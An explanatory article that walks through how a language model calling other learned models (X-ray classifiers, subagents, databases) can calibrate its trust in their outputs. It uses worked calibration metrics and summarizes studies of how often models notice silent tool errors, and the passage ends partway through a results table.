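# Calibrating trust when one model calls another learned model as a tool

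## What happens when one model calls another as a tool?

In tool use, a language model sends requests to other software and uses the results to write its answer. Many tools are deterministic tools, ordinary programs such as calculators or code interpreters that compute a specified function and give the right output whenever their input and code are right. Others are learned tools, which are models trained on data, such as image classifiers, weather predictors or other language models. A learned tool can return a wrong answer to a well-formed request, usually without an error message. The model that sends the request is the caller, and the learned model that answers it is the callee. The caller has to decide how much to trust the callee's answer. The errors considered here are the callee's own mistakes, since false outputs planted by an attacker are a different problem.

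The practice is a few years old. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) points to robotics work from 2022 in which language models planned tasks and passed the steps to vision models and robot controllers. Two systems associated with 2023 applied the pattern more generally. In visual programming, a language model wrote a short program whose lines called vision models. In HuggingGPT, ChatGPT split a request into subtasks, picked a public model on Hugging Face for each, and wrote up the results.

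In *X-Ragent*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to read chest X-rays with up to five tool calls per question. One of its tools is a larger language model, Qwen3.5-27B, which supplies facts about a suspected condition. On a benchmark of 2,500 six-choice questions, the trained system scored 67.4% without tools and 71.7% with them.

### One call from start to finish

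*MedRAX* (Fallahpour, Ma and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete example from its own chest X-ray assistant, in which GPT-4o is the caller. A user uploads an X-ray and asks the system to mark the main disease. GPT-4o first needs a diagnosis, so it calls a classifier, which returns scores for a list of findings, including effusion (fluid around the lung) at 95% and atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) at 86%. GPT-4o picks effusion and calls another model to locate "pleural effusion" in the image. That model returns the coordinates of a box. The user then reads that the X-ray "shows clear signs of pleural effusion" and sees the box drawn on the picture.

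In Sun and colleagues' notation, the caller constructs a tool input *i* from a task input *x* and some context *c*. The callee turns *i* into an output *o*, which the caller uses to write the final answer *ŷ*. Information about uncertainty can be lost at each step.

The call starts with a request, *i*, which in the MedRAX example consists of the tool's name and an image file. A radiologist judging a borderline shadow would also want to know the patient's age, whether the patient has a fever, and how common pneumonia is on that ward. Even if the user typed all of this, the caller could not pass it on, because the classifier accepts only pixels.

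The tool description that GPT-4o receives in MedRAX calls the classifier's scores predicted probabilities, but the scores have been rescaled, which makes them easy to misread. The classifier comes from *TorchXRayVision* (2021), an open-source library of chest X-ray models. The library rescales each raw score so that 0.5 marks a cut-off, chosen on held-out data to maximise the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. With raw score *x* and cut-off *t*, the displayed value is *x*/(2*t*) up to the cut-off and 1 − (1 − *x*)/(2(1 − *t*)) above it. The released model's cut-off for pneumonia is near 0.057, so a displayed 0.55 corresponds to a raw score of about 0.15.

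A displayed 0.5 marks the cut-off that maximises the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates. Assuming smooth score distributions, that score is equally common among patients with and without pneumonia, so seeing it does not change the odds, and the chance of pneumonia equals its share in the patient population. That share varies widely. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models, including this one, on 12 datasets, and pneumonia was present in 1% of the images in a Vietnamese dataset and 36% in a Japanese one. If the scores behaved alike in both places, a 0.5 would mean a 1% chance of pneumonia in the first and a 36% chance in the second. The scores probably behave somewhat differently, though. With thresholds set to catch 95% of positive cases, the share of negative images the model correctly cleared was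 15 percentage points lower in hospital data than on public benchmarks, on average across findings.

The calling system then converts the classifier's score to text. The library's documentation suggests treating any score above 0.5 as a positive prediction, so a system that follows this advice reports "pneumonia present" for both 0.55 and 0.99. *EviAgent* (Qi, Bu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can mislead the caller. In the paper's examples, its report-writing system lists the classifier's findings by name only, and the caller treats them as established. In one case, the radiologist had described mild congestion of the lung's blood vessels and faint streaks at the base of both lungs. The classifier returned "edema", a more serious finding, and the generated report described an opacity in the left lung "consistent with pulmonary edema".

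Qi and colleagues count this case in their system's favour because the log shows exactly which tool went wrong. That helps whoever audits the report later, but not the doctor reading it, and the caller had no number it could have used to write a more cautious sentence. Relying on the classifier is understandable, though. When Qi and colleagues removed it, a measure of the reports' clinical content fell from 43.6 to 23.1, below the 26.1 that the language model reached with no tools.

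The last losses of information occur when the caller writes its answer. In the MedRAX example, the answer omits atelectasis, at 86%, and replaces the 95% for effusion with "clear signs". The box is weak evidence for the diagnosis, though it looks like confirmation, because the locating model was given the diagnosis in its instructions. In the next turn, the system uses the box to decide which lung to outline, and by then nothing in the conversation marks the effusion as an estimate.

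Wang and colleagues block one such path. Their system takes measurements such as the width of the heart relative to the chest, which means little if the X-ray was taken from the wrong angle, so a separate check withholds the measurements when the view is unsuitable. The language model that supplies medical facts has no equivalent check. The caller first learns from worked examples when to consult that model and how to use its replies. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct final answers and penalizes each optional tool call, but no part of the reward measures whether the supplied facts were true.

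### Kinds of callee

How much of this the caller could recover depends on what sort of model is at the other end.

| Callee | What it returns | Possible sign of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A score for each label | The score, if the system passes it on |
| Detector or segmentation model | Boxes or outlined regions | A score per region, which many interfaces drop |
| Retriever | Documents or past cases | Similarity to the query, which is no measure of truth |
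| Specialist predictor | A quantity, structure or forecast | An error range, if the developers built one |
| Language model run as a subagent | Written text | Hedged wording or a stated probability |

A subagent is a language model that receives part of a task, sometimes with tools of its own, and returns a written result. Its output is the easiest for a caller to use and perhaps the hardest to assess, because a fluent paragraph reads much the same whether it is right or wrong. *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (Huai, Yang and Li, 2026) describes a system that calls two models of this general type, both medical models that take an X-ray and a question and reply in text. In one case they disagreed, and a caller with no record of their accuracy accepted the wrong answer. Huai and colleagues suspect that the caller chose it because it came with a more detailed explanation.

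One tool's output can also become another's input. EviAgent's retriever looks up past reports filed under the disease names it receives. In the edema case, it returned material on pulmonary edema, which looks like further evidence but mostly repeats the classifier's mistake.

### Trust, and the separate decision to call

Trust here means the caller's probability that a particular output is right for a particular input. Huai and colleagues use a slightly broader notion, a tool's reliability on a type of query. That is a sensible starting estimate, which the caller should then raise or lower based on the details of the case.

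Sun and colleagues count a tool's output as wrong only if it differs from the ideal output by enough to damage the task. If a household robot has to fetch a tomato, an object detector that labels the tomato an apple has failed, but mislabeling a loaf of bread on the counter may not matter.

The caller decides whether to call before there is any output to trust, based on the resources a call would use and how much it is likely to help. Suppose a caller alone gets 60% of X-ray questions right and a classifier gets 90%. Calling is clearly worthwhile. If the image then turns out to be a child's, and the classifier is right on only 55% of children's X-rays, the call was still a good decision, but the caller's trust in the reply should be 0.55.

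Research has concentrated on the earlier decision of whether to call a tool. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, January 2026) describes methods that call a tool when the model's uncertainty about its draft answer passes a threshold, and others that train the model to recognise the limits of its knowledge. It concludes that most of these methods do not address how to handle errors in what the tool returns. This is a judgement from reading the literature, without a count of methods. There is good reason to think the gap matters, because a caller's doubt about its own knowledge carries little information about how well a classifier performs on an unusual image. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, August 2026) similarly argues that noise from tools is external to the model, so the model cannot estimate it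 by introspection.

### Measuring confidence

If trust is a probability, there are standard ways to check it, whether the callee reports that probability or the caller estimates it.

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities *p*, it is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p*, in bits. If 0.55 is treated as a real probability of pneumonia, the entropy of "present, 0.55; absent, 0.45" is 0.99 bits, almost the maximum of 1 bit for two outcomes. At 0.95 it is 0.29 bits. The sentence "pneumonia present" corresponds to an entropy of zero, so converting the 0.55 to that sentence removes 0.99 bits of uncertainty. When the callee writes text, entropy should be computed over meanings rather than strings. Three equally likely replies that all report an effusion in different words give 1.58 bits over strings but zero over meanings. A low-entropy answer can still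 be wrong, since a classifier can assign a probability of 0.99 to the wrong label.

Calibration compares confidence with results. In the definition that Lin and colleagues give, a confidence estimate is calibrated if, among all answers given with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are correct. Of the answers given at 0.8, four in five should be right. (*TorchXRayVision* also describes its rescaling as calibration, but aligning a cut-off with 0.5 does not achieve this.)

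Two hypothetical callees each answer the same ten questions, and each gets seven right. Ten answers are far too few to judge a real system, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| | Callee A | Callee B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.9 on six answers, 0.4 on four | 0.7 on all ten |
| Correct answers | All six; one of the four | Seven of the ten |
| Expected calibration error | 0.12 | 0 |
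| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.50 |

Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the answers. For A the gaps are 0.1 (confidence 0.9, accuracy 1.0) and 0.15 (confidence 0.4, accuracy 0.25), so the result is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. B has one bin and no gap, so its error is zero. The result depends on how the bins are drawn, as Lin and colleagues warn. If all ten of A's answers go into a single bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, and A's error is also zero.

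The Brier score, which doesn't need bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. For A, the squared difference is 0.01 for each of the six confident answers, 0.36 for the one correct answer at 0.4, and 0.16 for each of the three wrong answers, for an average of 0.09. B scores 0.21. The score equals a term fixed by the overall accuracy, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating easy cases from hard ones. The accuracy term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both callees. A has a penalty of 0.015 and a credit of 0.135, while both are zero for B.

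AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A's seven correct and three wrong answers form 21 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 18 and ties in three, so A's AUROC is 19.5/21, or 0.93. All of B's pairs are ties, so B scores 0.5, the same as guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it doesn't measure whether they are believable as probabilities. Halving all of A's confidences leaves its AUROC at 0.93 but raises its calibration error to 0.35.

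B is therefore perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Lin and colleagues note that this holds for any model that attaches its overall accuracy to every answer. A caller using A can accept the six answers at 0.9 and check the other four, which catches all three mistakes with only one unnecessary check. A caller using B has no reason to check one answer before another.

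## How do a learned tool's errors differ from a calculator's?

Sun and colleagues set three conditions for a tool's output to be correct: the input must be accurate, the context must be correct and sufficient, and the tool itself must predict correctly. Context is the information about the situation that the tool needs beyond the request. For example, a household robot's planning tool cannot plan around objects in a cupboard that nobody has opened yet. A working calculator always meets the third condition, but a learned tool may fail it even when the first two are met.

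None of the conditions demands perfection, since only errors that damage the task count. Sun and colleagues express this as a tolerance ε on the distance *d* between the output *o* and the ideal output *o*′:

*d*(*o*, *o*′) > ε implies *s*(*ŷ* | *o*) < *s*(*ŷ* | *o*′),

where *s* scores the caller's final answer *ŷ*. A single value of ε is hard to apply in practice, though. Doctors commonly call a heart enlarged if it is wider than half the chest. A tool that returns a ratio of 0.55 when the true value is 0.60 leaves the conclusion unchanged, while one that returns 0.49 for a true 0.51 reverses it with a smaller error. The tolerance depends on the case and on the question.

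Sun and colleagues write that an output is accurate "if and only if" the three conditions hold, but in their formula the conditions are only sufficient. The weaker claim is correct, because a classifier that has learned a misleading cue can still give the right label, and two mistakes can cancel out. A run of correct answers is therefore limited evidence that the tool works as intended.

### Why calculators usually fail loudly

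Sun and colleagues' overview of tool errors lists only input failures for calculators and code interpreters. If the caller writes "15 x 58" instead of "15 * 58", the calculator rejects the request with an error message that shows what to fix. Input failures can also be silent. If the caller types "15 * 85" by mistake, the calculator correctly returns 1,275 and reports no error. The caller can still find the mistake by comparing the request with the original problem.

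*Tools Fail* describes a silent error as an output that has the expected form but is wrong and raises no exception. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, uses this criterion and excludes failures that arise only in the caller's reasoning or memory.

Learned tools can easily produce silent errors because they have no formal rules that separate valid requests from invalid ones. A chest X-ray classifier accepts any grid of pixels of the right size. It returns a full list of scores for a child's X-ray, an X-ray taken from the side or a photograph of a cat, unless its developers add a separate check, as Wang and colleagues did for the angle of the image. It can also mislabel a sharp, correctly taken X-ray.

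The errors differ because multiplication has a specification. A programmer can state the right output for every pair of numbers and check the code against it. Nobody can write down a rule that turns pixels into a diagnosis of pneumonia, so developers train a model on examples instead. Their evidence that the model works comes from a test set, a sample of cases with known answers. The test results give a caller evidence about cases that resemble the sample, and much less about others.

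The repair differs too. The caller can correct a faulty input or context and call again, but when the tool itself is at fault, Sun and colleagues suggest combining several predictions, adapting the tool or switching to another one. The caller first has to work out which kind of fault occurred, and a silent error provides little evidence of that.

### Repeatable classifiers and stale databases

Randomness is a poor guide to which tools to doubt. Many learned classifiers are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, ran one commercial product with locked settings on X-rays from 940 patients at three Turkish hospitals and one Bulgarian hospital. Of its 161 alerts for a nodule or mass, 91 were false. Sending one of those images through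 a fixed model again should produce the same false alert, so a caller learns nothing from repeating the call. A program that estimates an integral by random sampling gives a slightly different answer each time, but the user can estimate the likely size of the error from statistical theory.

Tools with no learned parts can also fail silently. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) gives the example of a cache, a store of recent results, that returns an out-of-date value of the correct type. Under the three conditions, this is best seen as a failure of context, because the code works but the stored data no longer match the world. The caller receives an ordinary number, and the language models in Kraishan's experiments were much less likely to react to a plausible wrong value than to an error message.

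*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) looked for silent failures in 15 biological databases and related tools that language models can call. The researchers used a language model to find possible faults in the documentation and code, tested them, and checked the results by hand. Of 198 test cases, 91 were real failures. The most common types were missing data or fields (38) and problems with searching, filtering or ranking (20). Because the tests targeted suspected faults, these numbers don't show how often ordinary requests fail.

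One of their examples is AMPSphere, a database of peptides that may kill microbes. Its website shows estimated probabilities that a peptide is antimicrobial or damages red blood cells, but the interface that software uses leaves them out, so a caller would not know they exist. An interface can also truncate results, returning the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the caller then describes as "the records".

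These failures still differ from a classifier's. An engineer can find a missing field by comparing the interface with the website, and one correction fixes it for every later request. A date stamp or record count would let the caller detect many of them. A classifier's mistakes on unusual X-rays have no single cause, and retraining to fix some can introduce others.

Search tools fall between calculators and learned tools. Fetching a document by its identifier is a plain lookup, but many search tools use a learned model to decide which documents are relevant. Sun and colleagues list several ways search can fail, including ambiguous queries, incomplete databases and results for the wrong sense of a word. Singh and colleagues found that the search in ChIP-Atlas, a database on gene regulation, returned similar matches instead of exact ones. In one test it could not distinguish a molecule from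 its chemically modified form. The results were genuine records, but some were irrelevant to the question.

### The same tool on different cases

A learned tool's reliability depends on which cases it receives, even if the tool itself doesn't change. A calculator that multiplies correctly does so no matter how many products the caller needs or how hard the caller finds them.

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of the cases that have a disease (90% sensitivity) and clears 90% of those that don't (90% specificity). The table shows its results on 1,000 cases from each of two populations.

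| | Half have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correct positives | 450 | 45 |
| False positives | 50 | 95 |
| Share of positives that are right | 90% | 32% |
| Share of negatives that are right | 90% | 99.4% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

In the second population, the 950 healthy people produce 95 false positives, about twice the number of true positives. In general, with sensitivity *a*, specificity *b* and disease share *π*, the probability that a positive is correct is *aπ* / (*aπ* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *π*)). Overall accuracy is 90% in both populations, so it does not reflect the change in how reliable a positive is. A useless tool that always answers "no disease" would score higher in the second population, at 95%.

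Basar and colleagues' results show a similar effect at four hospitals. The share of patients with a pleural effusion visible on the X-ray ranged from 4% to 33% across the hospitals, and the share of effusion alerts that were correct ranged from 14% to 89%. If sensitivity and specificity had equaled the pooled values of 84% and 87% at every hospital, the difference in disease share alone would have produced a range of roughly 22% to 76%. Sensitivity and specificity also varied between hospitals, which widened the range, although one hospital had only 13 patients with an effusion.

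Sensitivity and specificity often change with the population, although the worked example holds them fixed. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared models across datasets and found that the models typically kept their high sensitivity on new data but lost specificity. If specificity in the example fell from 90% to 80%, only 19% of positive results in the population with 5% prevalence would be correct.

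Alerts can be more reliable at a hospital where the disease is rarer. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, at four US health systems. They set the alert threshold at each site to catch 60% of cases. At the University of Michigan, 4.1% of the hospital visits they analysed involved sepsis and 13% of alerts were right. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, 1.8% involved sepsis and 20% of alerts were right. The warning system raised false alarms for 17% of patients without sepsis in Michigan and 4% in Cleveland. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict in the more complex patients at specialist centres such as Michigan's.

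A learned tool can be less accurate than its description implies if the caller sends it only hard cases. Suppose a tool is 95% accurate on the easy 80% of cases and 70% accurate on the remaining 20%. Its average accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90, and the developers put 90% in its description. A caller that answers the easy cases itself and consults the tool only on the hard ones gets answers that are 70% accurate, so the error rate is three times the 10% implied by the description. If the caller would have been right on 75% of those hard cases by itself, adopting the tool's answers makes its results worse, even though the tool's stated accuracy is 90%.

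The size of the effect depends on whether the same cases are hard for both models. If a share *h* of the calls are hard for the callee, its accuracy across all the calls is 0.95 − 0.25*h*. When the caller's difficulties are unrelated to the callee's, *h* stays at 0.2 and accuracy stays at 90%. At *h* = 0.5, accuracy is 82.5%. *Mind the Tool Failures* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared several chest X-ray models and found that each got some cases right that the others missed, which is some evidence that difficulties overlap only partly. A blurred image, however, is likely to be hard for any model. When a caller uses the tool because it is unsure, as in many of the methods in the previous section, the tool's accuracy is likely to be at least somewhat lower than the advertised figure.

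### Accuracy and calibration at a new hospital

Changes in disease share and case difficulty are forms of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those its developers trained or tested it on. Moving a model to another hospital can change both at once, along with the scanners, the patients and the way doctors label images.

Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, measured the effect of such a move. They trained two standard image networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on 191,027 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford dataset, to detect pleural effusion and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). They then tested both networks on MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a Boston hospital. AUROC here compares the scores of images with the condition to those of images without it.

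| Model and condition | AUROC, CheXpert | AUROC, MIMIC-CXR | Expected calibration error, MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pneumothorax | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.022 |
| DenseNet-121, pneumothorax | 0.935 | 0.810 | 0.049 |
| ResNet-50, effusion | 0.932 | 0.855 | 0.181 |
| DenseNet-121, effusion | 0.926 | 0.853 | 0.100 |

The drop is clearest for effusion, where the 95% confidence intervals for the two datasets do not overlap. The CheXpert test set had only 202 images, so the pneumothorax results there are imprecise. ResNet-50's interval runs from 0.81 to 0.99, which includes its result in Boston. The reversal in the pneumothorax rows, where DenseNet-121 scored higher on CheXpert and lower on MIMIC-CXR, is uncertain for the same reason.

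Calibration depended heavily on the condition. ResNet-50's effusion scores in Boston were off by 18 percentage points on average and its pneumothorax scores by only 2, although it ranked images about equally well for both. The small pneumothorax error is limited reassurance, because when most images are healthy, a model can achieve a low average error by giving nearly all of them low scores. When ResNet-50 was wrong about pneumothorax, its mean confidence was 0.83.

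Zhang, Lam and colleagues also investigated why DenseNet-121 lost more accuracy on pneumothorax. They used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a score. It highlighted the upper right lung in 15 of the 18 images where the model confidently and correctly found a pneumothorax, and in all eight confident false positives. The researchers suspect that the model had learned where pneumothorax tends to appear in the Stanford data, where procedures such as inserting a catheter on the right side cause many of the cases. This is only suggestive with so few images, but it would explain how a model could score well at one hospital by relying on a cue that misleads it at another.

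A learned tool's calibration can also get worse while it still ranks cases well. In *AI-Assisted Multilabel Diagnosis of 12-Lead Electrocardiograms*, researchers moved an unchanged model for reading heart recordings from a German dataset to one from Ningbo in China. Its AUROC held up, but its expected calibration error rose from 0.124 to 0.210. For the two rarest diagnoses in the new data, only 18% and 14% of positive predictions were correct. A caller could still have used the scores to decide which recordings to review first, but should not have read them as probabilities.

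Some models hold up better at a new site. *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction* describes a model that uses chest scans to find hearts that pump too little blood, and reports that its calibration remained stable at an outside institution. Its Brier score there was 0.117 (lower is better). About 17% of the scans at that institution were abnormal, so giving every patient a probability of 17% would have scored 0.144. The model's probabilities were only modestly better than the base rate.

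*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) compared hospitals patient by patient and found that prediction error rose as patients became less like those in the development data. A model's average accuracy can therefore fall at a new hospital with many unfamiliar patients, even if the model remains reliable for the familiar ones. For a caller, the current case's resemblance to the development data is more useful than the name of the hospital.

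### What a single accuracy figure can tell a caller

An accuracy figure in a tool's description is a reasonable starting estimate for a case drawn at random from a population like the test set. It also limits how inaccurate the tool can be on part of that population. If a tool is 90% accurate overall, it must be at least 50% accurate on a group that makes up 20% of the population, even if every error falls in that group. For a group of 10% or less, the figure sets no minimum, because the tool could be wrong on every member. It also sets no minimum for cases outside the tested population.

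Many published accuracy figures come from tests on data similar to the model's training data. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that identify standard views in pregnancy scans. Only 27 tested the model at a centre that had not supplied training data, and accuracy there was lower by a median of 6.4 percentage points.

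It is hard to guess in advance how much to discount a developer's reported performance. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compares independent studies of prediction models from Epic, a large US supplier of medical record software, with the company's own figures. For a model that predicts when patients will deteriorate, the AUROC was 0.80 in Epic's figures and 0.79 in the independent studies. For the first version of its sepsis model, Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83, while the independent studies averaged 0.65 and individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. For an end-of-life model, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.76, but two of the three independent studies covered only cancer patients, so part of that gap may come from testing the model on a narrower group.

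The figure also depends on what the testers counted as an error. Basar and colleagues confirmed each finding with a CT scan but excluded abnormalities that an X-ray could not reliably show, including nodules smaller than 6 mm. The product's 77% sensitivity for nodules and masses therefore applies only to those an X-ray can reliably show. If a model calls the tool to check whether a patient has any nodules at all, the tool should be expected to miss more than 23% of them.

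A caller needs more than the tool's average accuracy to adjust the estimate for its own cases. If it knows the sensitivity, the specificity and the share of positives it expects, it can calculate that a positive from the "90% accurate" classifier has a 0.32 probability of being correct in one population and 0.90 in another. If it has separate results for easy and hard cases, it can also account for the fact that it calls the tool only when it is stuck.

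## Do language models notice when a tool returns a plausible wrong answer?

A caller that has no breakdown of a tool's accuracy can still judge an output by what it already knows and by whether the output makes sense. Researchers corrupt a tool's replies to test how well language models do this. The models catch some errors but miss many, and they often repeat a wrong value even after expressing doubt about it.

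### The broken calculator

Sun and colleagues ran an early test in 2024, on models that are now several generations old. They generated 300 arithmetic problems, each with three whole numbers and two operations, such as 9 × (20 + 7). The easy problems used numbers up to 20 and the hard ones used numbers up to 1,000. The prompt showed each problem with a calculator's result, which the researchers had corrupted in one of three ways. They replaced a digit (changing 25 to 21, for example), added or removed digits (25 to 205), or flipped the sign (25 to −25).

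They then tried three prompts meant to make the models more wary of the tool. The first warned that the tool "can sometimes give incorrect answers" and asked the model to verify the output. The second added a confidence score to this disclaimer. The third gave a checklist for whether the sign, the magnitude, the last digit and the other digits were correct. The table shows the percentage of problems each model answered correctly when prompted to reason step by step.

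| Model | No tool | Broken calculator, no warning | With disclaimer | With confidence score | With checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80 | 46 | 81 | 79 | 80 |
| GPT-4 | 89 | 86 | 89 | 89 | 91 |
| Command-R | 52 | 29 | 42 | 44 | 47 |
| Command-R+ | 76 | 60 | 84 | 82 | 76 |
| Gemini-1.5 | 90 | 93 | 95 | 95 | 90 |

Three of the five models did much worse with a broken calculator than with none. They tended to copy the wrong result and invent a justification for it. GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5 lost little accuracy. When the prompt did not ask for reasoning, all five scored below their best result without a tool, and GPT-3.5 got only 23% right. Part of that larger drop comes from the prompts, because the best scores without a tool came from prompts that asked for reasoning, and most of those prompts also included worked examples.

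*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports a similar reversal for agents, which are callers that carry out a task over several steps. With everything else held fixed, agents that received persistently misleading replies could do worse than agents that received no evidence.

Sun and colleagues' experiment used a confidence score that a real tool could not supply. Because a calculator doesn't report confidence, the researchers computed the score from the number of characters that separated the displayed result from the true answer, which a tool could do only if it already had the true answer. Even so, the score added almost no benefit beyond that of the plain disclaimer. The checklist also relied on inside knowledge, because its items matched the corruptions the researchers had chosen.

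Spotting an error was easier than correcting it. In a second version of the test, the model only had to accept or reject the calculator's results, half of which were correct. With step-by-step reasoning and no warning, GPT-4 judged 96% of the results correctly and Command-R judged 59% correctly; guessing would give 50%. The larger models rejected most of the wrong results even on problems they could not solve themselves. When warned, the smaller models rejected many correct results too.

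The models seem to have judged answers partly by how the numbers looked. Their rejection rate depended more on how many characters had changed than on the numerical size of the error, and it dropped sharply for answers above a million.

### A robot's object detector

Sun and colleagues also tested naturally occurring errors in ALFRED, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. They took outputs from an existing robot system's object detector, which is a learned tool, and from its planner, which chose the robot's next action with a hand-designed search algorithm. GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 Pro received the robot's view and the state of the task, then accepted or rejected each output. The models were supposed to accept a detection if its mistakes did not matter for the task.

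The researchers scored the models with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. With the best prompts, GPT-4o scored 69 on the detector and 60 on the planner, and Gemini scored 67 and 65. These results are modest, because a model that rejects everything would score 67 if F1 is computed on rejections and half of the outputs deserve rejection. The models seem to have leaned toward rejection, since they did very badly on detector outputs that contained no mistakes. They often noticed that something was wrong but could not tell whether it mattered.

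A checklist of common failures raised Gemini's score on the planner from 49 to 63 when the prompt did not ask for reasoning. Both models scored slightly lower when given the detector's own confidence scores, which a real system would have, than when given no warning. The test was small, with 490 planner outputs and 214 detector outputs.

### Loud and quiet failures

In these tests, the model only had to deal with one output. Kraishan examined faults that occur in the middle of a longer task. The experiment used 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, in which an agent works with simulated services such as a file system, a travel-booking site or a trading account. Kraishan's software could inject a single fault at one point in each task. Three kinds of fault (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) were loud, meaning that the agent received an error message. In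 the fourth, quiet kind, the call succeeded but the software altered the returned value, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

The study tested six models, a standard "instruct" version and a reasoning version from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. It included 1,920 trials, some without faults. In 226 trials the planned fault never occurred, usually because the agent did not call the affected tool. The analysis covers the remaining 1,694.

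| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| An error message | 936 | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% |

The three loud faults produced nearly identical rates (91.2% to 91.6%), although they call for different responses. An agent can recognise an error message without knowing anything about the task, but to catch a wrong value it has to compare it with something else, such as the capacity of a fuel tank or the length of a list it saw earlier.

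The last row is needed because an agent that questioned every result would score 100% on the other two. In some of the 58.8%, the agent would have raised a problem whatever the tool had returned. If agents raise such objections at the same rate whether or not the value is wrong, the corruption itself triggered a reaction in (0.588 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268), or about 44%, of the trials where the agent would otherwise have raised no problem.

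An agent's flags are less reliable when the tool is rarely wrong. If a tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 calls, an agent that flags results at Kraishan's rates will flag about 59 wrong results and 241 correct ones, so only about one flag in five marks a real error.

Reasoning models were no better at noticing. In 450 matched pairs of fault trials, they treated the result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the instruct model from the same family. The gap was largest for Qwen, at 16.6 points, and too small to be reliable for DeepSeek. But the reasoning models were 10.4 points more likely to change their next action. The share of tasks that recovered was about the same (2.4 points lower, 95% confidence interval −9.3 to +4.5). Three pairs of models are too few to generalize about reasoning models, and DeepSeek's reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so those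 calls never ran.

Kraishan counted a task as recovered if the simulated services ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model. This measure is noisy, since two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a quiet fault matched 60.4% of the time, which is within normal variation. Only a missing tool clearly reduced the rate, to 39.9%. However, the measure can miss failures caused by quiet faults. If an agent reads a wrong account balance and reports it to the user, the account itself doesn't change, so the task would count as recovered.

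All the detection figures depend on what the agents wrote. A language model read each tool result and the agent's next message, without being told whether there had been a fault, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. As a check, Kraishan coded 100 trials by hand. On the 92 that the model had also coded, the two agreed 85.9% of the time (kappa 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). An agent that doubted a wrong result but did not mention it counts as having missed the error. This could particularly affect the comparison of reasoning and instruct models if reasoning models settle some doubts before they write a message.

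### Errors that should be obvious

Much of the earlier work on tool failures dealt with obvious faults, and Kraishan describes two examples. PALADIN trained agents on failed tool calls and raised their recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%. ReliabilityBench measured how often agents still finished their tasks after timeouts, rate limits, partial responses and renamed parameters. Success on such tests is weak evidence that an agent will notice a wrong value returned without an error message.

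*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) directly compares error messages with corrupted values. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once without a fault and four times with one. The fault is either an error message or a corrupted value, and it either disappears after one call or persists. A language model wrote the corrupted values and was instructed to make them detectable by common sense. Examples include a temperature of −50°C in a city, Tokyo's weather in reply to a question about Beijing, and a confirmed booking with no booking number.

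The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when the fault disappeared after one call, so repeating the call would have returned the right data. The second figure in each pair is from runs where the prompt warned the agent about tool failures.

| Model | No fault | Error message | Corrupted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 49 → 76 | 6 → 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71 | 60 → 65 | 7 → 43 |
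| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70 | 68 → 71 | 12 → 26 |
| GLM-5.1 | 76 | 60 → 66 | 8 → 15 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 57 | 37 → 44 | 10 → 9 |

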